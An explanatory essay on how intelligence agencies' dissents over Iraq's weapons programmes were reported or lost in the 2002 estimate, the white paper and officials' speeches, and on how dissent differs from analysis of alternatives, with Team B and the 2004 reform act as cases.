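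In *Statement by Director of Central Intelligence George J. Tenet* (2003), Tenet argued that the tubes were obviously not central to Energy's view, since Energy rejected them as evidence but still believed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. He pointed out that the CIA had centrifuge and rocket experts too, and that the tubes were only one of six grounds for the judgment. The others were Iraq's attempts to buy magnets, balancing machines and machine tools, its efforts to keep its weapons scientists together, and activity at suspect sites.

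Tenet was right that Energy accepted the conclusion, and a conclusion with six good reasons behind it can still hold if one of them fails. But the CIA's own nuclear analysts told the committee that the tubes were the principal part of their case. If Energy was right about the tubes, the CIA had lost its main reason for the conclusion.

The other grounds were also weak. The machinery had many ordinary uses, and the agencies gave the committee nothing that connected it to a nuclear programme. According to the estimate, many workers at a planned magnet factory came from Iraq's old centrifuge programme. The official in charge of the estimate later conceded this was a mistake. The CIA could find no further evidence that Iraq had recently reassigned its nuclear scientists, and the activity at the suspect sites turned out to have been going on for years.

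Energy also based its "yes" on reports about uranium from Africa. No other agency gave these reports much weight, and INR had called the claims highly dubious. So Energy rejected the CIA's main evidence, and the rest of the majority, including the CIA, put little weight on some of Energy's. The estimate's phrase "most agencies" hid this disagreement. Energy's agreement may even have made the conclusion look stronger than it was, because an agency sceptical about the tubes had apparently reached it from other evidence.

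The Silberman-Robb commission called Energy's stance a "flawed analytical position". A former senior intelligence officer told the commission that the position had "made sense politically but not substantively". Energy's own analyst at the September meeting denied that the department had faced political pressure, but conceded that it had not wanted to say before the war that Iraq was not rebuilding the programme. Energy's dissent on the tubes deserves more trust than its agreement on the programme, because it had detailed technical work to support the dissent and very little to support the agreement.

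### The drones

The key judgment on Iraq's drones went further than the text it summarised. The agencies wrote in the key judgments that Iraq was developing a drone "probably intended to deliver biological warfare agent", but in the biological section they admitted that they had no information linking the current drones to that purpose.

The Air Force thought the drones were too small to spread biological agents effectively. It also noted that Iraq was trying to buy equipment suited to airborne surveillance. The majority relied heavily on Iraq's past. Before the Gulf War, Iraq had worked on converting a fighter jet into a pilotless aircraft that could spray biological agents, and in 1991 inspectors had found 11 drones at a biological weapons site. But the agencies gave the Senate Intelligence Committee more than 20 reports on the newer small drones, and none suggested that Iraq probably meant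 them for biological attack.

The Air Force was the only named dissenter, but many analysts elsewhere shared its view. INR's drone analyst told the committee's staff that he agreed with the Air Force. He had not joined the dissent, probably because of the rush, and because the Air Force had already made the point. The DIA's analysts also agreed but saw no need to dissent, because the body of the estimate never described biological attack as the small drones' main purpose. Even the CIA later told the committee that it had thought most Iraqi drones were for reconnaissance or target practice. It said those uses fell outside the scope of an estimate about weapons of mass destruction.

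So the number of dissenting agencies badly understated how many experts doubted the judgment. An agency that agrees with a dissent has little reason to add its name if it assumes readers will weigh the argument, so readers who count names instead will underestimate the disagreement. When a January 2003 estimate discussed the drones again, the DIA and the Army joined the Air Force's dissent.

Another judgment about the drones had no dissent in October, because most agencies had not seen the relevant intelligence. Iraq had tried to buy route-planning software with maps of the United States, and the agencies wrote that this "strongly suggests" an interest in attacking American targets. The CIA's analysts knew that the buyer might have ordered the maps by mistake, but the CIA did not send other agencies a report on this until 18 November. In January, after reading it, the Air Force, the DIA and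 the Army dissented from this judgment too.

### What investigators found

The Iraq Survey Group, a team of more than a thousand people, searched the country for weapons after the invasion. It concluded that Iraq had not tried to restore its ability to make nuclear weapons after 1991. Saddam remained interested in doing so once sanctions ended, but the skills and equipment had steadily decayed.

The Senate committee instead asked whether the judgment was reasonable on the evidence available before the war. In conclusion 27 of its 2004 report, it found that the intelligence did not support the judgment that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and it explicitly agreed with INR. This finding is a better test of the dissent than whether INR turned out to be right, because an agency can be right by luck. INR had claimed only that the evidence fell short, and the committee reached the same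 view from the same evidence.

INR still slightly overestimated Iraq's nuclear activity, because it thought Iraq was making at least a limited effort to acquire nuclear weapons capabilities. The Survey Group found that Iraq had improved some skills and equipment that a centrifuge programme could have used, but it found no sign that Iraq intended them for that use.

Investigators agreed with Energy and INR about the tubes. The Senate committee found, in conclusion 29, that the information available before the war indicated the tubes were meant for conventional rockets. The Silberman-Robb commission blamed poor analysis more than bad luck, because the agencies knew the critical facts or could have found them. The Survey Group concluded that Iraq's purchases were "best explained by its efforts to produce 81-mm rockets".

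The Survey Group did find, however, that Iraq had accepted cruder home-made tubes for the same rockets shortly before the war, so it is unclear why it had demanded such precision from foreign suppliers. The Group largely blamed bureaucracy. The rockets were inaccurate, the minister in charge wanted quick results, and frightened engineers tightened the specifications without finding out what was wrong. Iraq already owned 500 tons of wider aluminium shafts, whose diameter would have suited centrifuges better, and it was using them in its rocket work.

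Some of this was known before the invasion. IAEA inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002 and found the Nasser plant making rockets, with 13,000 finished ones in stock. Many of the old tubes had corroded outdoors, which explained why Iraq wanted a protective coating on the new ones. On 7 March 2003 the agency's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of any use for the tubes other than rockets.

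INR was also right about the African uranium, though the committee criticized the other agencies less on this point. It thought that until October 2002 they could reasonably suspect Iraq might be seeking uranium in Africa, but that they overstated the evidence by writing that Iraq was "vigorously trying" to get it. That month the United States obtained documents about a supposed sale by Niger, and an INR analyst quickly became suspicious of them. In March 2003 the IAEA showed that they were forged. The CIA then concluded that the original reports of the deal had come from the same forged papers. The Survey Group found only one offer of uranium to Iraq after 1991, from a Ugandan businessman, and Iraq had apparently turned it down.

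The inquiries also supported the Air Force's dissent. The Senate committee found that it reflected the intelligence on the drones more accurately than the main text did, and the commission listed the majority's view of the drones among the estimate's errors.

### The errors that nobody dissented from

No agency dissented from the judgment that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, as Tenet stressed in August 2003. The agencies thought Iraq probably had at least 100 metric tons of chemical agents and possibly as much as 500. The Survey Group found no biological stockpile and no substantial chemical one, and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992. INR had been careful about the nuclear evidence, but it made the same mistake as the other agencies about chemical and biological weapons.

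The agencies' agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, because much of it depended on the same informant rather than on independent sources. The most alarming biological claim, that Iraq had mobile factories for making germ weapons, came almost entirely from an Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball, who had made it up. A foreign intelligence service interviewed him and would not let the Americans question him directly. The Pentagon's human intelligence service circulated almost 100 reports from him to the other agencies.

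The agencies had high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons, but only moderate confidence in their forecast of when it would have a nuclear weapon. A reader who used the dissents and confidence levels to find the estimate's weak parts would rightly have doubted the nuclear judgment but trusted the claim about chemical and biological stocks, which was also wrong.

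## How the Iraq dissents were lost before they reached decision-makers

Few decision-makers read all 90-odd pages of the 2002 estimate. Most relied instead on the five pages of key judgments, a one-page summary for the president, a public white paper, or speeches that drew on these. The table shows what people could learn about four disputed judgments from each source.

| Document | Iraq is rebuilding its nuclear programme | The tubes are for centrifuges | Iraq sought African uranium | The drones are for germ attacks |
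|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full estimate, 1 October 2002 | INR's dissent | INR's and Energy's dissents, with reasons | INR's doubt, on page 84 | Air Force's dissent |
| Key judgments | INR's dissent | INR's dissent with reasons, Energy's without | Claim absent | Air Force's dissent |
| President's summary | Contents unknown | INR's and Energy's view, by one account | Contents unknown | Contents unknown |
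| White paper, 4 October 2002 | "Most analysts" agree | "Some" disagree, no agency named | Claim absent from its key judgments | "Most analysts" agree |
| State of the Union, 28 January 2003 | No dissent | No dissent | Claim made, no dissent | Claim absent |
| Powell's UN speech, 5 February 2003 | No dissent | Disagreement mentioned | Claim absent | No dissent |

The dispute over the tubes survived best. INR's broader doubt about the nuclear programme stayed secret until the White House released the key judgments in July 2003, four months after the invasion.

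### What the white paper left out

The CIA published its unclassified white paper a week before the Senate voted to authorise war. The paper served as the public version of the estimate, but work on it began months before senators asked for an estimate in September 2002. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, National Security Council officials asked for a public paper in May, and a CIA analyst had an early draft by 22 May. Prados (2008), of the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, posted a draft from July. Once the estimate was under way, the National Intelligence Council's staff decided to declassify the estimate's key judgments and use them in the white paper.

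*A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004), from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, lists the cuts and additions made to the estimate for the white paper. The Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* reprints the declassified key judgments and marks the words missing from the white paper. In the extracts below, BW means biological warfare and CW means chemical warfare.

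| Subject | Classified key judgments | White paper |
|---|---|---|
| Germ weapons | "We judge Iraq has some lethal and incapacitating BW agents" | "Iraq has some lethal and incapacitating BW agents" |
| Chemical stocks | "we have little specific information on Iraq's CW stockpile" | No equivalent |
| Nuclear programme | "in the view of most agencies", Iraq is rebuilding it | "most analysts assess" that Iraq is rebuilding it |
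| Tubes | Energy "assesses that the tubes probably are not part of the program" | "some believe that these tubes are probably intended for conventional weapons programs" |
| Drones | The Air Force's intelligence director "does not agree" | No equivalent |

By Carnegie's count, the drafters removed "we judge" or "we assess" from five findings, turning judgments into statements of fact. They also dropped the box of confidence levels, where the agencies had reported low confidence about when Saddam would use his weapons and whether he would attack the United States or share the weapons with al-Qaeda.

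The dissents took up about 400 words of the classified key judgments. The white paper replaced them with the 12 words in the table about the tubes. Readers learned that some specialists disagreed, but not that they included the Energy Department, which knew the most about centrifuges. The only trace of the Air Force's objection was the word "most". The Senate committee concluded that readers got "an incomplete picture of the nature and extent of the debate".

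Even "most" gave too strong an impression of agreement about the tubes. The majority included two agencies whose main job is to collect intelligence, the National Security Agency and the agency that handled satellite images. The committee found that the four agencies that analyse intelligence from all sources had split two against two.

The white paper also added the words "potentially against the U.S. Homeland" to the estimate's list of ways Iraq could deliver germ weapons, which were bombs, missiles, aerial sprayers and covert operatives. The Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* reports that the committee asked Tenet and the official who had overseen the estimate who was responsible, and that neither knew.

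By cutting caveats and dissents, the drafters consistently made the agencies look surer and more united than they were. Most of the changes also made the threat look greater, though Senator John Rockefeller, the committee's vice chairman, went slightly too far when he complained that they "broke all in one direction". As Carnegie points out, the drafters also cut a judgment that Iraq had probably developed genetically engineered germ weapons, and they replaced "possibly as much as 500" tons of chemical agents with "a few hundred".

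The official in charge of the white paper told the committee that he had removed "we" for style. He did not know whether the paper would be issued by the intelligence agencies or the whole government, so readers might wonder who "we" were. He also thought the heading "key judgments" made it clear that the statements under it were assessments. Yet the agencies' 1998 white paper on Iraq used "we" only once and still conveyed doubt, with phrases such as "the evidence strongly suggests".

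Officials gave a different reason for leaving out the agencies' names. They said the Council kept disputes between agencies out of public papers to avoid giving the other country a cover story. If Iraq learned that an American agency thought the tubes were for rockets, it could publicly claim the same. But the white paper already disclosed that some specialists believed the tubes were for conventional weapons, and Iraq had told UN inspectors about its rocket tubes in 1996. Naming the Energy Department would have added little to Iraq's cover story, and it would have greatly helped American readers judge how seriously to take the doubt.

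### The president's summary

The Council's staff prepares a one-page President's Summary of each estimate, and the agency heads approve it. Senator Richard Durbin disclosed, in remarks appended to the Senate committee's report, that 80 copies of the October 2002 summary had gone to the White House. Three committee staff members read it and took notes, but the CIA refused to give the committee a copy.

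Accounts of the summary's contents conflict. Jehl (2004), in *Bush and CIA Won't Release Paper*, cited congressional officials who said the staff's notes showed few of the estimate's qualifiers and none of its dissents. Waas (2006), in *What Bush Was Told About Iraq*, quoted from the summary. In the passage he quoted, most agencies judged that the tubes were "related to a uranium enrichment effort", while INR and the Energy Department thought they "more likely are intended for conventional weapons uses".

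Waas is more convincing about the tubes because he quotes the wording, whereas Jehl's sources were describing other people's notes on a classified page. Officials also told Waas that Tenet handed the summary to President Bush, who read it in front of him. If so, Bush knew in early October 2002 that two agencies disputed the main evidence for a revived nuclear programme. But Waas quotes nothing about INR's broader doubt or the Air Force's view of the drones, so Jehl's sources may have been right that the summary left those out.

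### The speeches

On 7 October, less than a week after he received the summary, Bush gave a speech in Cincinnati. He cited Iraq's attempts to buy tubes for gas centrifuges as evidence of a nuclear programme and did not mention the disagreement.

A draft of the Cincinnati speech also included a claim that Iraq had sought 500 tons of uranium in Africa. Tenet called Stephen Hadley, the deputy national security adviser, and got it removed. In January a less specific version of the claim appeared in the State of the Union address.

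An official explained how this happened in the White House's *Senior Administration Official Holds Background Briefing on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2003). The speechwriters had worked from the estimate, and one draft included "We also know that he has recently sought to buy uranium in Africa." The day before the speech, the staff decided that Bush would be more credible if he explained how the government knew each thing. They preferred not to cite a secret estimate, so they cited a British document that was already public. In the final version, Bush said "the British government has learned" that Saddam had sought the uranium, and gave no sign that INR doubted it.

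Secretary of State Colin Powell spoke to the UN Security Council eight days later. He acknowledged that experts disagreed about the tubes and left out the uranium claim. INR, which was part of his department, had reviewed his draft. *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr 2004) reports that most, but not all, of the material INR objected to was removed. Powell did not tell the Council that INR doubted the case that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, or that the Air Force disagreed about the drones.

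### How many members of Congress read the estimate

Any member of Congress could read the full text, but only in person, without staff and under guard. Aides responsible for the document said that no more than six senators and a handful of House members had read beyond the five-page summary, according to a Washington Post report excerpted by OODA Loop (2004), a security news site.

The Hill's *Few senators read Iraq NIE report* later found that 22 of the senators who had voted on the war said they had read the full estimate before the vote. The offices of another 38 said the senators had not read it or could not recall, and the rest declined to comment or did not reply.

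Neither figure is reliable. The Intelligence Committee told The Hill that it had no record of who read the estimate, so neither figure can be checked. The senators were also answering in 2007, when it was embarrassing to have voted without reading it. A former senior aide told The Hill that the true number was below ten.

The figure of six can also look better supported than it is. The American Spectator's *Intelligence Failure* quotes a New York Times Magazine article that took the figure from a television interview with Rockefeller, but his spokeswoman told The Hill that he was only repeating the Post's report.

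Even by The Hill's count, most of the senators who answered had relied on summaries and briefings. Senator John Kerry, who voted for the war, said he had read the summary but not the full report, because he "got it from them straight" in briefings by senior administration officials. A senator who relied on these briefings instead of the full report depended on those officials to bring up the dissents.

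### Compression, placement and selective quotation

Some of the dissent was lost in summarizing, beginning with the estimate's own key judgments. A CIA analyst told the Senate committee that the flat claim that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons could have reflected the body of the text more accurately. An INR analyst said that with more time the agencies could have made the key judgments better reflect "what was in the back of the book". Later papers left out more. Kerr notes that the CIA's analysis of the weapons declaration Iraq gave the UN in December 2002 omitted INR's doubts about the uranium.

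Writers can drop a dissent without intending to mislead. Readers can't understand a dissent without the judgment it disputes, so a writer with room for only one will keep the judgment.

Placement did the most damage to INR's doubt about the uranium claim, which appeared 60 pages after the claim itself. In the White House's *Press Gaggle with Ari Fleischer and Dr. Condoleeza Rice* (2003), Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, called it a standard INR footnote "59 pages away from the bulk of the NIE". When reporters at the background briefing a week later asked how she and Bush could have been unaware of INR's reservations, the official replied, "They did not read footnotes in a 90-page document."

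That may be a fair explanation for the uranium, but not for the nuclear programme as a whole. As a reporter pointed out to the official, the first paragraph of the key judgments referred readers to INR's main dissent. Rice also incorrectly told reporters that INR had not dissented from the view that Iraq was rebuilding its programme.

Officials quoted selectively when they spoke about the tubes, which neither compression nor placement explains. Rice publicly claimed in September 2002 that the tubes "are only really suited for nuclear weapons programs" (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). The New York Times later found that her staff had heard months before she said this that the Energy Department's experts thought the tubes were probably for rockets. According to Waas, Rice and Vice President Dick Cheney also received a memo on 10 January 2003 that discussed the doubts of INR, Energy and the International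 Atomic Energy Agency. Bush cited the tubes in the State of the Union 18 days later without mentioning any doubts.

Rice said in July 2003 that if there were doubts about the intelligence behind the estimate, nobody had told her, Bush or Cheney about them. In the same conversation she recalled a long discussion about how Powell should describe the tubes, because there had been "a real debate going on".

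### The defence

Tenet insisted that the dissents had reached the administration. In a statement quoted in the New York Times article *How the White House Embraced Disputed Arms Intelligence* (2004), he said that "alternative views were shared" after the agencies drafted the estimate. He also said he had made clear to the White House that the nuclear case was weaker than the chemical and biological one. In August 2003, he had argued that the estimate "went to great lengths to spell out those views".

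The summary Waas quotes supports Tenet on the tubes, and the full estimate gave the dissenters' reasons. But Tenet also published the white paper, which did not show the public who disagreed, so he shares responsibility for that omission.

The White House argued that a president does not have to disclose every dissent. The official at the background briefing compared this to a president proposing a $20 billion tax cut without mentioning that one adviser wanted $18 billion. The comparison is poor because the size of a tax cut is a policy choice, whereas whether Iraq had sought uranium was a question of fact, and the public could not see the secret evidence.

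The official could have made a better argument from the agencies' record. They had underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, which gave George W. Bush a reason to prefer the more worrying majority view. He could have accepted that view and still acknowledged that experts disagreed, as Powell did about the aluminium tubes.

Secrecy justified some of the cuts. Three days after publishing the white paper, the CIA (2002) told the Senate committee's chairman that it had to balance open debate against giving Saddam "a blueprint of our intelligence capabilities". That is a good reason to conceal an informant or a satellite's abilities, but cutting the words "we judge" probably kept nothing useful from Saddam.

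### Whether better wording could have changed the outcome

The dissents could have been clearer. In the key judgments, the Department of Energy gave no reason for its view of the tubes, though it could have added in one line that the tubes matched a rocket Iraq already made. In *Spooks and the Art of the Dissenting Footnote*, Carlin attributes such unexplained objections to a lack of space and adds that no one expects a footnote to change anyone's mind.

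INR had more room for its dissent but began by conceding that Saddam had nuclear ambitions. At another briefing in July 2003, the White House (2003) used that passage to argue that even the dissenting agency saw a threat. If INR had opened by saying that the evidence did not show a revived programme, the dissent would have been harder for officials to use this way.

But better wording would probably not have changed the president's mind. Cheney said on 26 August 2002 that there was "no doubt" Saddam had weapons of mass destruction, and on 8 September that Saddam had "reconstituted his nuclear program". Cheney made both statements before any senator had asked for the estimate, which the administration never requested. One analyst told the Senate committee that "the going-in assumption was we were going to war".

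Durbin noticed that officials asked few questions about the dissents on weapons, but many about the agencies' finding that Iraq had only weak links to al-Qaeda. He thought they did so because the weapons analysis supported a war they had already chosen and the terrorism analysis did not. Durbin opposed the war, and he was inferring the officials' motives, since the committee had not interviewed senior policymakers. But in July 2003, after the administration had withdrawn the uranium claim, the White House official said that Bush's judgment about Iraq's nuclear programme had not changed, which fits Durbin's explanation.

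Congress was, in principle, more open to persuasion. Durbin read the estimate and noted that Energy and INR disagreed with the other agencies about the tubes. He proposed authorising force only against an "imminent threat", lost 70 to 30, and voted against the war. Senator Patrick Leahy told The Hill that the estimate had been enough to make him vote no. But Senator Joseph Biden, who said he had read it, voted yes, and Senator Pat Roberts said it had convinced him that Iraq had the weapons.

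These cases can't show how much the dissents mattered, because sceptical senators may have been more likely to read the estimate. Durbin, for example, had asked for it because he already suspected officials were exaggerating. The Senate authorised the war by 77 votes to 23, so 28 senators would have had to switch sides to defeat it, assuming Cheney would have broken a tie in favour. A senator who accepted every dissent could still have voted for war because of the claim that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, which no agency had disputed.

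Objections made in person had more effect on the speeches than those made in writing. The White House removed the uranium claim from the Cincinnati speech after Tenet phoned, but used it in the State of the Union despite INR's written doubt. After his own analysts went through his draft, Powell qualified the claim about the tubes and dropped the one about uranium. He still told the Security Council that Iraq was hiding banned weapons.

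## Analysis of alternatives, and how it differs from dissent

No agency dissented from the 2002 judgment that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Dissent brings a rival view to readers only when an agency holds that view and its head will sign it. Analysis of alternatives does not require anyone to hold the rival view. The drafters themselves ask what else could explain the evidence, or how else events could turn out. In 2002 they could have written a page on what they would expect to see if Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons years earlier and was hiding the fact.

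Readers should draw different conclusions from a dissent than from an analysis of alternatives. INR's dissent showed that one agency's specialists had looked at the nuclear evidence and found it inadequate. A section on alternative explanations shows only that the drafters thought of other explanations. Readers who mistake such a section for a dissent will infer a split among experts that may not exist. If they mistake a dissent for an analysis of alternatives, they will discount a serious objection. Both mistakes are easy to make because estimates often label an agency's dissent an "alternative view".

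### Who has to believe the rival view

In its directive on analytic standards, ODNI defines analysis of alternatives as the systematic evaluation of differing hypotheses about what has happened or may happen. Analysts should discuss matters such as each alternative's likelihood and the assumptions behind it. They should also name indicators, which are observations that would make an alternative more or less likely. For Iraq's aluminium tubes, the drafters could have set out the rocket explanation next to the centrifuge one and named orders for centrifuge bearings as an indicator. Readers would then have known what to look for in later reports.

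Analysts also use three related methods. In devil's advocacy, a manager assigns someone to make the best case against the prevailing judgment. A red team reasons as an adversary would, for example by working out how a foreign government might hide a weapons programme. People also use "red team" loosely for any group that attacks a plan or a conclusion. In competitive analysis, a second team gets the same evidence as the first and reaches its own conclusion.

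| Practice | Who puts the rival view | Do they have to believe it? |
|---|---|---|
| Dissent | An agency that took part in the estimate | Yes |
| Analysis of alternatives | The drafters of the main text | No |
| Devil's advocacy | A person assigned to attack the main judgment | No |
| Red team | A group playing the adversary | No |
| Competitive analysis | A second team with the same evidence | Yes, but they should not start out believing it |

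The requirement in the last row is the hardest to meet in practice. A second team's conclusion is useful evidence only if the team could have reached a different one. Team B, the best-known American experiment in competitive analysis, did not meet this requirement.

### What Team B was given

In August 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of prominent outsiders, proposed a competitive analysis to President Ford. Its members thought that the estimates had been understating the progress of Soviet strategic weapons. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978), William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, replied that the board should first examine an estimate already under way, and the agency heads unanimously supported him. The board examined that estimate, found weaknesses in it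 and asked again for a competitive analysis in April 1976.

By then George H. W. Bush had replaced Colby, and he agreed. The source notes in the State Department's *Intelligence and the Experiment in Competitive Analysis* show how informally the two sides settled the ground rules. One of Bush's officials drafted the letter that the board would send Bush setting them out. He asked Bush if he could pass the draft to the board, and Bush wrote on the request, "Let her fly!! OK." The estimators were in a weak position that month because eight days earlier the CIA had published a paper that doubled its figure for Soviet defence spending without changing its count of Soviet weapons.

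The experiment had three outside panels. Two dealt with technical questions, the accuracy of Soviet missiles and the state of Soviet air defences. The third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, dealt with Soviet objectives and is the one people usually mean by "Team B". All three could examine the data available to the government's analysts, who were then working on that year's estimate of Soviet strategic forces.

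By its own account, excerpted in the National Institute for Public Policy's *Intelligence Report of Team B*, the third panel was to determine "whether a good case could be made" that Soviet objectives were more ambitious and threatening than the estimates allowed. These instructions were close to a devil's advocate's, because they specified which side to argue. Unlike a devil's advocate, however, the panel's members believed what they wrote. The advisory board had taken an active role in choosing them, and the Senate committee found that they represented only one segment of expert opinion.

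So Team B was organized as a competitive analysis, but its assignment resembled a devil's advocate's, and its members believed what they argued, as dissenters do. The Senate committee concluded that the choice of members had determined the outcome in advance.

Two senators on the committee disagreed. Daniel Patrick Moynihan argued that the board wanted to know why past estimates had been misleading, so it made sense to pick people who had doubted them. Malcolm Wallop thought the committee was in effect accusing the panel of dishonesty. But honest people can still reach a predictable conclusion if they were chosen for their views. Moynihan's argument is a good reason to commission a critique, but not to treat it as an independent second opinion, since the panel was asked to look for the case it found.

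### What Team B concluded

Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives*, a 56-page report dated December 1976, mainly accused the estimators of "mirror-imaging", meaning that they assumed Soviet leaders would think as American leaders would in their place. Americans generally regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide and nuclear weapons as a way to deter it. The panel thought the estimators had read this attitude into Soviet behaviour because they relied on satellite pictures and other technical data and neglected what Soviet strategists wrote.

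The panel believed that Soviet leaders had apparently concluded they could fight and win a nuclear war, wanted the forces to do so, and might feel that those forces were within reach. It warned of a possible short-term threat "cresting, say, in 1980 to 1983". It also thought the Soviet Union might well expect to gain enough superiority within ten years to challenge vital Western interests directly by force.

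The panel concentrated on what the Soviet Union wanted and did not try to assess its chances of getting it. It also spent much of its effort on old estimates, although the board and Bush had agreed that the panel would write alternatives to parts of the 1976 estimate. Readers could have compared those alternatives with the official text point by point.

### How the claims fared

The advisory board was right that the estimates had a poor record on Soviet missile numbers. In the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, the historian Raymond Garthoff compares the forecasts with the forces the Soviet Union later built. Throughout the mid-1960s the estimators forecast far too few intercontinental missiles, because they assumed that Moscow wanted only enough to deter an attack. The Air Force dissented from the 1964 forecast and predicted a higher number, 600 to 900 missiles,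 which was also much too low.

Team B's own claims did worse. The table compares some of them with the official forecasts, using Garthoff's figures and, for missile accuracy, figures from a Soviet official's papers that Podvig (2008) reports in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*. Accuracy is measured as the distance from the target within which half the warheads should land, so a smaller number means a more accurate missile.

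| Who judged | Judgment | What turned out to be true |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 estimate | 400–700 intercontinental missile launchers by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| 1966 estimate | 800–1,200 launchers by mid-1976 | 1,601 |
| Agencies in 1974 | New multiple-warhead missiles accurate to about 470 m at best | 650–700 m |
| Estimates after 1976 | The same missiles accurate to about 400 m | 650–700 m |
| Team B | 500 Backfire bombers by 1984 | 235 |
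| Team B | A mobile missile-defence system | Never fielded |
| Team B | A growing military effort with no economic limit in sight | Moscow had just cut the rate of military spending and did not raise it for nine years |

Garthoff concludes that virtually all of Team B's criticisms of the 1976 estimate proved wrong, and that the errors always exaggerated the threat. Some of Team B's reasoning would have been hard to refute with any evidence. For example, US intelligence had found no sign that the Soviet Union was developing ways to detect submarines without using sound, and Team B regarded this as ominous.

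The estimates of missile accuracy show that a well-run process does not guarantee a correct answer. The Senate committee thought the technical panels were the best part of the experiment, with real give and take between the two sides. Yet after the outsiders challenged the official figure of 470 metres, the agencies moved to 400, which was further from the truth. Podvig presents the change as a result of the challenge, whereas Garthoff attributes revisions of this kind to new evidence rather than Team B's arguments. On either account, the exchange did not lead the agencies to the right answer.

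The committee had chosen not to judge which side was right about the Soviet Union. Wallop objected that nobody can assess the quality of opposing arguments without asking which is correct. He was right, although he expected the answer to favour Team B.

Soviet intentions are harder to establish than missile numbers, and Garthoff concedes that the evidence still cannot fully resolve the argument. But the evidence suggests that Team B's view of those intentions was wrong. In 1981 the agencies estimated that a well-executed Soviet strike could destroy 75 to 80 percent of America's land-based missiles in their silos. Podvig calculates that Soviet forces barely reached that capability in 1991, and he concludes that Moscow concentrated on being able to retaliate.

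Team B may still have had a point about mirror-imaging. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* describes interviews in which former Soviet officials said they had not regarded the nuclear balance as stable, although American theory held that it should be. But nearly all of them also said they thought the United States was preparing to strike first. Team B had noticed that Soviet leaders did not think like Americans, but it attributed to ambition what may have been largely fear.

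Defenders of the panel have often pointed to its influence. Moynihan noted in 1978 that its views had gone "from heresy to respectability" in Washington within about a year. The National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank, still credits it with changing how the CIA assessed the Soviet threat. This influence isn't evidence that the panel was right, because officials adopted several of its worries years before anyone could check them.

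### The same argument as a signed dissent

Much of what Team B believed also appeared as a dissent in the 1976 estimate. The intelligence chiefs of the armed services wrote that the nuclear buildup was part of a planned Soviet effort to dominate the world. The Air Force went further and wrote that the Soviet Union had made great strides towards being able to win a war at any level. INR dissented in the opposite direction. It doubted that Soviet leaders expected their strategic position to improve enough in the next ten years to change their behaviour substantially, and denied that winning a nuclear war was one of their practical goals.

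Readers of the estimate therefore saw two named objections to the main text, one more alarmed than it and one less, while readers of Team B's report saw only the more alarmed view, with no reply. This supports Senator Gary Hart's complaint, in his separate views on the committee's report, that Team B's champions had overlooked the procedures for disagreement that estimates already had. He pointed out that the Defense Department had more people working on the official 1976 estimate than either the CIA or the State Department. Wallop replied that dissenters had until recently been "confined to little footnotes". That was a reasonable complaint about layout, but by 1976 rival views had begun to appear in the main text.

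Neither the agencies' dissents nor Team B covered what happened ten years later, when Mikhail Gorbachev was leading a weakening Soviet Union and offering concessions to end the arms race. No agency dissented in favour of that future, presumably because none expected it. Garthoff writes that the estimators had needed "a more imaginative and far-seeing 'Team C'". This is the best argument for analysis of alternatives. Drafters who had to describe several plausible paths for the Soviet economy might have written about stagnation and retreat, and the early signs of each, without any agency having to endorse that forecast.

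### What the 2004 act requires

In 1978, the Senate committee treated alternative analysis and dissent as separate practices. It recommended more competing and alternative analyses, from panels without narrow preconceptions, and also that estimates "openly express differences of judgment" and give the reasons for them. After the intelligence failure over Iraq, Congress wrote both ideas into the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004.

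The 2004 act requires the Director of National Intelligence to ensure that the agencies regularly conduct competitive analysis, and to assign someone to ensure that they conduct "alternative analysis" where appropriate. The act treats alternative analysis as another name for red-team analysis, so it uses "red team" in the loose sense. A separate clause requires the Director to ensure that differences in analytic judgment reach policymakers. Since 1992, the law had required the National Intelligence Council to include agencies' alternative views in its estimates whenever the Council considered this appropriate. The 2004 act removed that discretion and requires the Council to include them.

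The act also created checks on analysts' work. According to ODNI's *Objectivity*, someone must be responsible for ensuring that finished intelligence is objective, independent of politics and properly argued, and the Director's office must review analytic papers in detail. Under section 1020, analysts must also have someone to consult when they think politics or bias has distorted a judgment.

That person is now the analytic ombuds, who can advise, arbitrate and start inquiries. Analysts outside the Director's office must normally try their own agency's procedures first. Individual analysts have no right to dissent in an estimate. The ombuds gives them some help, but a complaint does not show their view to the estimate's readers.

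### The fourth and seventh standards

The Director's office turned these duties into working rules in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which contains nine "tradecraft standards" for analytic papers. The directive was first issued on 21 June 2007 and reissued on 2 January 2015. An account in CENTRA Technology's conference report *Government-Private Sector Analytic Tradecraft Standards* (2020) traces its foundations to standards that George H. W. Bush issued in 1976, the year he approved Team B.

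Under the fourth standard, analysis of alternatives, analysts should identify and assess plausible alternative hypotheses, especially when a judgment is very uncertain, the subject is complex, or an unlikely event would have serious consequences. An estimate can meet this standard even when every agency fully agrees with it.

The duty to report disagreement comes in the final sentence of the seventh standard, which mainly requires analysts to explain whether a judgment has changed since their earlier papers. Under that sentence, readers should also learn of significant differences in judgment, "such as between two IC [intelligence community] analytic elements".

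| Duty | 2004 act | Directive 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Examine rival explanations and outcomes | Alternative analysis, where appropriate | Fourth standard |
| Tell readers when agencies disagree | Differences must reach policymakers, and estimates must include agencies' alternative views | Seventh standard, final sentence |
| Hear analysts' complaints of bias | A person to counsel, arbitrate and inquire | Analytic ombuds |

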